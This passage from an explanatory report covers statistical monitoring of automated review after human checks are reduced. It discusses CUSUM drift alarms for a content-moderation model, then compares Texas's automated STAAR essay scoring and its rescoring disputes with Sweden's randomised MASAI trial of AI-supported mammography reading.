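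The p-chart starts afresh each week, so two or three slightly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward. The team chooses a normal error rate *p*₀ and a bad one *p*₁ that it wants to detect, then updates a running score after every check:

new score = max(0, old score + step).

The step is ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) for an error and ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) for a correct output. With *p*₀ = 0.83% and *p*₁ = 4.3%, an error adds about 1.66 and a correct output subtracts about 0.036. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct outputs can't keep lowering it and delay a later alarm.

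If the team sets the alarm at a score of 5, three errors in a row fall just short, at 4.98, but four errors within any 49 checks always trigger it. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives an equivalent form in which an error adds 1 and every check subtracts a constant, here 0.021. The score tends to rise when the error rate is above that constant, or 2.1%.

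### How a cut in review lengthens the delay

Once the rate has risen to 4.3%, the score takes about 125 checks on average to reach 5. At the normal rate of 0.83%, it reaches 5 by chance about once every 11,800 checks. How many days each takes depends on the number of checks a day. During the campaign the model misses 400 violations a week, or about 57 a day, compared with 11 a day in an ordinary week.

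| Checks a day | Alarm threshold | Average delay | Violations missed meanwhile | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 days | about 140 | 8 months |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 days | about 710 | 3 years |
| 10 | 3.35 | 8.4 days | about 480 | 8 months |

A lower threshold only partly makes up for fewer checks, as the last row shows. A team that accepts the same number of false alarms a year as before can cut the delay from 12.5 days to 8.4, but that is still more than three times the delay with 50 checks a day.

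Every cut in review lengthens the time a fault goes unseen, so an organisation has to choose the cut and the acceptable delay together. It can start by deciding how much harm to accept. If it accepts an average of 100 missed violations before an alarm, it has an average of 1.75 days to detect the fault and needs 125 / 1.75 ≈ 71 checks a day. At 10 checks a day, the average would be about 700 missed violations.

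Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the rate only doubles, to 1.65%, the alarm takes about 1,060 checks on average, which is three weeks at 50 a day or three and a half months at 10 a day. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related method also shrinks as the harm grows. This is more reassuring for a team worried about sudden campaigns than for one whose model is slowly getting worse.

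These figures also assume that the team knows its normal error rate. If the rate is 1.2% instead of 0.83%, false alarms come about every 3,000 checks, or every two months at 50 a day. Careless reviewers delay real alarms. If they catch 70% of the errors in the sample, the average delay in the campaign rises from 125 checks to about 234. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, they report an error rate of 0.59% during the campaign. That is below the assumed normal rate, so an alarm would be even less likely than in an ordinary week.

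### Testing for harmful change

A CUSUM always raises a false alarm eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the team looks. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as a rise of one percentage point in the error rate.
2. From labelled cases collected before the cut, calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
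3. After each new labelled case, update a lower bound on the current error rate, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The test includes a tolerance because many changes in the data do no harm. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones. Moving the digits within the image looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently did enough damage to trigger an alarm. The test works without assumptions about the kind of change, but it needs true labels, which may arrive late.

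When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record delays detection of a new fault. Suppose the model's error rate is 0.83% for 100 days and then jumps to 4.3%. The average passes 2% only after another 50 days, even before any allowance for sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that a team can instead start a new test at every time point and act on the first alarm from any of them. This gives up the lifetime guarantee and controls the average time between false alarms, as a CUSUM does. For a team that mainly fears sudden campaigns, the CUSUM seems the better choice. The lifetime guarantee is more useful when an alarm has serious consequences, such as taking a product off the market.

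Adding model-generated labels to human ones speeds up the test a little. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With the best labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. That was still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit, even though the test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

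Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for detecting drift. Li ran a common one, a rolling-window z-test repeated after every observation, on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

### Monitors that need no human labels

Some signals need no human review because they come from the inputs or the models. They cover every output and can reveal drift sooner than human checks. For example, the jump in flagged messages during the campaign week would be visible on the first day. But each signal misses some kinds of drift.

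Monitoring the **input distribution** means comparing the words, languages and lengths of current messages with those of earlier ones. It can't detect a change in which inputs count as violations. If a new policy bans a phrase that people already use, the messages look the same as before, but the model is now wrong about many of them. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this kind of change in two domains, and none of its label-free measures changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who exploit the same gap by keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. Even when harmful content changes, it may be too small a part of the total to affect an overall measure, so *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic posts, also monitors harmful content separately.

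The flag rate can stay level when two changes cancel out. Suppose violations double to 4% of messages and the model's sensitivity halves to 30%. The model then flags 312 messages a week instead of 316, but misses 280 violations instead of 80.

**Model confidence** falls when cases look unfamiliar or ambiguous, but spammers whose messages look harmless can raise it.

**Disagreement between models** helps detect drift when the models have different weaknesses. If neither model has learned a new code word for a drug, both pass messages that use it and the disagreement rate stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) similarly found that asking an LLM judge repeatedly and pooling its answers adds little when the errors are correlated.

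A change in any of these signals is a good reason to check more outputs, but steady signals are weak grounds for checking fewer, because they can miss the evasive campaigns that a moderation team most needs to catch.

### What an alarm should trigger

The team should return to normal or full checking of new outputs as soon as an alarm goes off, even before anyone knows the cause, because the model keeps passing messages during the investigation. It should then rescore the fixed reference set, which takes little time.

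If the model's answers have changed, the safest repair is to return to the earlier version, where the supplier still offers it. Otherwise, Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if only their average has moved, rescoring the cases if their order has changed, and rejecting the new version if it no longer separates good cases from bad. Adjustment has limits even when only the average has moved. Sunkavalli found that 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove a false average drop of 133 points. But for one harsh model, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of a pass mark after a similar adjustment.

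If the reviewers' answers have changed, experts should judge the recent audit sample again, blind, and the team should correct its error record. If neither has changed, the incoming cases are the likely cause, and the team should look for a wording, language or source that the errors share. An adaptive search like the one Zhou and colleagues propose can help find it.

Fixing the model doesn't correct the outputs it has already passed. In the campaign, an average delay of 2.5 days leaves about 3,300 passed messages to re-examine, and a delay of 12.5 days leaves about 16,500. At 50 cents a message, reading them all costs about $1,650 after the shorter delay and $8,250 after the longer one. Cutting from 50 checks a day to 10 saves $20 a day, so the extra $6,600 from one such campaign cancels about 330 days of savings, without counting the harm done by the extra violations.

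The team has to decide how far back to recheck the model's verdicts. With a CUSUM, the last time the score was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the problem began, but the team should also check random samples from earlier days until the error rate is back to normal. To reduce the reading, it can run the repaired model over the stored messages and have people review every one whose verdict changes, starting with those that could do the most harm. People also need to check a random sample of the unchanged verdicts, because the repaired model may still make some of the old model's mistakes. This is possible only if the organisation has kept the messages and a record of which model version judged each one and when.

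Before the team reduces review again, it should measure the error rate on a fresh blind sample and reset the CUSUM. It should not simply adopt the higher rate as the new baseline, because that would stop the alarms and leave the extra violations in place. At 50 checks a day, the team should expect a false alarm about every eight months, and it should keep enough trained reviewers available to investigate each alarm as if it were real.

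## Two programmes that cut human review: Texas essay scoring and Swedish breast screening

Texas and a breast screening service in southwest Sweden have both cut human review on a large scale and published detailed results. Texas lets software score most written answers in its school tests, and defends this mainly by showing that the software agrees with human scorers. The Swedish service used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, in a randomised trial that followed women for two years to see who developed cancer.

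### How Texas scores written answers

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade to high school. A 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions, according to The Austin Chronicle. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost up to $20 million more a year, and in December 2023 they introduced an automated scoring engine. The state hired about 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, and saved about $9.8 million.

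The engine measures features of an answer's grammar, spelling, organisation and meaning, and learns how those features relate to marks from answers that people have already scored. It is not a chatbot. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people score at least 25% of answers, and every answer in the Spanish version of the tests.

In spring 2024, the reading and language arts tests had 16 short-answer questions and eight essays, and pupils gave 9.69 million answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state chose which ones people would score:

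1. Fixed rules gave zero to answers that were blank, too short, mainly in Spanish or mostly copied from the test. Nobody read these.
2. About 10% of the remaining answers went to people at random.
3. Answers with unusual features, such as many words the engine had never seen, went to expert scorers.
4. Answers for which the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth also went to people.

The engine alone scored the rest. Adding up the agency's figures for short answers and essays gives these totals:

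| How the answer got its final score | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person, chosen at random | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Person, because of unusual features | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Person, because of low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Engine or fixed rule alone | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The low-confidence share is above 10% because two versions of the engine, one trained before the tests and one after, each flagged the tenth of essays it scored with the least confidence.

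The scorers did not see the engine's score, and their score replaced it. Two people read each essay, and if their scores differed by more than a point, an expert decided the score. A quarter of the short answers that went to people also had a second reader. The state could therefore compare the engine with people, and people with each other, on a random sample of about 30,000 to 47,000 answers per question.

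### What the 2024 figures show

For short answers, the engine's rate of agreement with people had to be less than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with each other. The other criteria were the 2012 essay-scoring rules described earlier. Short answers had to pass the comparison with the human quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), final essay scores had to meet the 0.70 minimum, and both had to stay within the limit on the difference in average scores.

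The table gives averages across questions. An essay receives 0 to 6 points for its ideas and 0 to 4 for language conventions, such as spelling and punctuation.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine matches person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: two people match | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Essay ideas: engine matches people | 54% | 38% |
| Essay conventions: engine matches people | 58% | 38% |
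| Essay ideas: QWK | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Essay conventions: QWK | 0.84 | 0.54 |

All 24 questions met the criteria in the random sample. In the low-confidence sample, 10 of the 16 short-answer questions failed the exact-agreement test. That is a good sign for the design, because the confidence score picked out answers the engine handled badly. Together, the two samples imply that the engine would match people on about 90% of the short answers it scored alone, and on about 58% of essay scores for ideas and 63% for conventions.

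The engine's scores exactly matched the human ones on little more than half of essays, but human readers are inconsistent too. On the fourth-grade essay, the QWK between two readers scoring ideas was 0.73. The reliability formula that Uto uses predicts a QWK of about 0.84 between one pair of readers and another, and the engine's was 0.87. On all 16 essay scores, the engine's QWK was above the predicted human value or within about 0.01 of it. If different readers' errors are unrelated, the engine was about as accurate as the two people it replaced.

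This evidence has some weaknesses. A few days after testing closed, the agency retrained the engine on part of the random sample and then rescored every answer, so the new version was tested partly on answers it had learned from. The overlap probably made little difference, because the engine matched human scorers 87.8% of the time on short answers kept out of the training. But the answers kept out were mostly ones on which two readers had agreed, which are presumably easier to score.

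The overlap may have changed the result for one tenth-grade question. The engine's agreement was 7.1 points below the human figure on the answers kept out of training, which fails the test, but 4.6 points below in the full random sample, which passes. Even in the full sample, the question failed for boys (a gap of 5.5 points) and for pupils still learning English (5.8 points).

The automatic zeros leave a larger gap in the evidence, because the random sample behind the agreement figures excluded them. The fixed rules gave zero to about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, and to almost 16% of those in third grade. Blank pages don't need checking, but about 125,000 essays received zero because at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage, question or directions. A weak writer who quotes heavily may still deserve a point or two, and a random check of a few thousand of these essays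 would show how often that happens.

### Daily monitoring and retraining

During testing, the agency reviewed four daily reports on the share of answers sent to people by each route, the engine's agreement with people in the random sample, agreement by route, and agreement on low-confidence answers. The agency told the Chronicle that if the engine does not match human scoring well enough, it stops scoring, retrains the engine and rescores all affected answers.

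How soon the agency can retrain depends on how fast people score essays. The 2024 retraining used only 17% of the essays in the random sample, and 6% for tenth grade, because people had not yet scored the rest. The agency has said it wants human scores sooner so that it can retrain earlier in the testing period.

The agency is also considering a further cut, suggesting that people may not need to read answers that the engine flags for unfamiliar vocabulary. Experts had scored all of the roughly 65,000 answers flagged for this reason, and 97% to 100% of them, depending on the question, received a zero. The case for this cut is fairly strong because the experts scored the whole group blind. At 99% agreement, one pupil in a hundred in that group would still lose credit, and the agency would need to keep sampling the group to notice if that share rose.

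### The dispute over rescoring

In 2025 the Dallas school district asked for people to rescore 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 rescored tests received higher scores. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted in 2025, 85% received higher scores, and in nearly 40% of cases the increase was at least four points on a 10-point scale. The district's superintendent called the two years of results "a pattern".

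At one Dallas high school, seven of the 59 pupils whose tests the district submitted for rescoring went from failing English to passing. The Chronicle reports that in Arlington, another Texas district, rescoring raised the results of 38 schools, and some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter grade.

The agency replied that essay marking always involves some variation, that districts appeal only when a score seems likely to rise, and that people had originally scored some of the appealed answers. It added that districts had submitted only about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests statewide, and that scores had changed on nearly 6,200 of those submitted. Those changes are 0.2% of all tests, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody rescored the others.

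The 35% in Dallas also doesn't measure how often the engine is wrong. Districts choose which tests to appeal and pay $50 for each one whose score doesn't change, so they have good reason to submit tests whose scores look too low. The agency never lowers a score on appeal, so if people would have given an essay fewer points than the engine did, the result counts as unchanged.

The 2024 random sample shows roughly how much these rules matter. People and the engine gave different scores for ideas on about 46% of essays. If the differences went equally in both directions, rescoring every essay would raise about 23% of those scores, even if the engine were no harsher than people. That share would reach 35% if teachers were 1.8 times as likely to submit an essay that people would score higher as any other essay, which experienced teachers could probably manage.

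The third-grade results are much harder to explain this way. By the same calculation, about 20% of third-grade essays would rise. For 85% of submitted essays to rise, teachers would have to be about 22 times as likely to submit an essay that deserved more points than one that didn't. They would have to be about nine times as likely to produce the 70% success rate of third-grade appeals statewide. The size of the increases is also suspicious, because at most 15% of third-grade scores in the 2024 sample could have differed by four points or more in either direction.

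Something specific to third grade in 2025 therefore probably went wrong. The engine may have scored that essay question badly, or the people who rescored it may have been more generous than those whose scores were used to train the engine. The automatic zeros could also be the cause, because an essay wrongly given zero would gain several points when rescored. We can't use the 2024 figures to tell which explanation is right, because the questions were different and the engine is trained separately for each one.

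The districts also suspected the engine of causing a wider fall in scores, including a large number of zeros. The 2024 sample is evidence against that. The engine gave essays an average of 4.26 points out of 10, while people gave 4.22, and it gave zero for ideas less often (25% against 29%). These figures exclude the automatic zeros. Two other factors could also explain the low scores. The redesign changed the essay questions and their marking rules, according to slides from the Texas Education Agency (2024), and Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing, believes that achievement really declined.

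### What a fair comparison would need

The state could test the districts' complaint directly with a new sample:

- It would choose answers at random from those that the engine or a fixed rule had scored alone.
- People would score them without knowing the original score or whether anyone had appealed, and scores could fall as well as rise.
- Other people would rescore a matching sample of answers that had originally been scored by people, to show how much change comes from ordinary variation between readers.
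- Where the scores differed, several experts would judge the answer independently.

The agency could run a quicker check on the appeals it already has by comparing how often scores rose for answers first scored by the engine and for those first scored by people. If the rates were similar for the same questions and original scores, the engine would be an unlikely cause. If the engine's scores rose much more often, the agency's explanation of normal variation would be much less convincing.

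A group of districts sued over the 2024 school ratings, partly because of the automated scoring, and lost on appeal in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'", the Morning News reports. That is correct, but it also limits the state's own evidence, because high agreement in a random sample doesn't show which one was right either.

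The ruling also doesn't establish that the engine is accurate. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals explained in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) that the districts had to show that the education commissioner exceeded his legal powers. The state presented testimony from several testing experts, while the districts presented no experts and relied on administrators who found the results surprising. In the Chronicle, David DeMatthews, an education policy professor at the University of Texas, finds the rescoring results worrying but not decisive. His main concern is that people will stop monitoring the engine over time.

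Since December 2025 Texas has automatically rescored essays when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). A law that replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year will require a similar practice. Rescoring directs human attention to the cases where a small error matters most. The original criteria did not do this, because they set no limit on how many pupils could end up on the wrong side of a pass mark. But the change helps only pupils just below a boundary, while those just above one keep scores that may be too high.

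In September 2026 a separate review gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils. The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had scored none of the answers involved, so the episode is not evidence about the engine.

### How the Swedish trial cut reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether one reader would be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

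In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies of past examinations, the top tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening.

A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the Swedish trial cut human review less than Texas did. Radiologists could also see the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. Because the trial both reduced the number of readers and gave the remaining ones more help, it can't show whether cutting the second reader would be safe without that help.

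The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. To pass, AI-supported screening had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the trial continued.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and cancers for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for missed cancers in January 2026.

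| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. But the main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, and some are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram.

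Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported screening would be non-inferior if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than screening with two readers. They chose that margin by weighing interval cancers against the saving in radiologists' work. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion.

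The result does not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends well above 1. If the rate with two readers is 1.76 per 1,000 women, the upper end of the confidence interval would mean about 32 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. A health service has to decide whether to accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings. The higher sensitivity and the lower observed rate make such an increase unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

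### What agreement could not have shown

If the researchers had only measured how often the AI agreed with two radiologists, any cancer that the AI flagged and both radiologists missed would have counted as the AI's error. A cancer diagnosis a year later shows whether the AI or the radiologists were right without relying on the judgement of either. Following all the women also greatly reduces verification bias, because it can reveal missed cancers in women whose mammograms looked normal.

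The trial also measured outcomes when radiologists used the AI. A radiologist who sees a risk score of 2 may look less carefully, and a blind comparison of the AI with a radiologist would not detect that. In the trial, any cancers missed for this reason added to the interval cancers in the AI group.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been caught early, which is the purpose of screening, while others might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). Two years of follow-up can't distinguish the two. Overdiagnosis also raises measured sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a correct detection.

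Such evidence takes a lot of time and work to collect. Fewer than two women in 1,000 have an interval cancer, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The main result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined, and throughout the trial half the women's mammograms still needed the usual two readers.

The breast-screening trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version put 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in the top risk group, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). This suggests that version 2.1 would sort mammograms at least as well as version 1.7, though past examinations can't show how radiologists would respond to its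 scores.

All the trial's mammograms also came from one brand of machine, and radiologists at a single unit read them. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, so results could differ in a service with less experienced staff. Other studies offer some support but measured different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI was non-inferior to two radiologists in the number of cancers found, and so was AI alone. Finding a similar number of cancers at screening does not show how many will appear later.

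### Which evidence is better

Texas's random sample contained more than 900,000 answers, so sampling error hardly affects its agreement rates, whereas the Swedish result depends on about 175 interval cancers. But the Swedish trial compared how patients fared under the new and old systems, which is more important than how closely the Texas engine's scores match those of human scorers, who often disagree with each other.

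An essay has no equivalent of an interval cancer, so Texas could not copy the Swedish design exactly. It could get closer by having several experts score a random sample of essays, then comparing the scores from both the engine and the usual pairs of readers with the experts' average. It could also report how many pupils each method puts on the wrong side of a pass mark. Neither check would take years, and both would address the judge's objection better than more agreement rates would.

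Texas has an advantage once review has been cut, because it draws a new random sample at every round of tests and can notice within days or weeks if the engine starts to disagree with people. The Swedish trial is over, and interval cancers appear too late to give quick warning of problems with a new software version or a new type of mammography machine.

A screening service that adopts the Swedish method therefore needs faster checks as well. Having a second radiologist read a random sample of the single-read mammograms would help less than random sampling does in Texas, because a sample of 2,000 would contain only about two cancers that screening could find. The service would probably learn more by tracking the distribution of risk scores, the recall rate and the share of detected cancers in the top risk group, and by testing each new version of the AI on stored mammograms from women whose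 later diagnoses are known.
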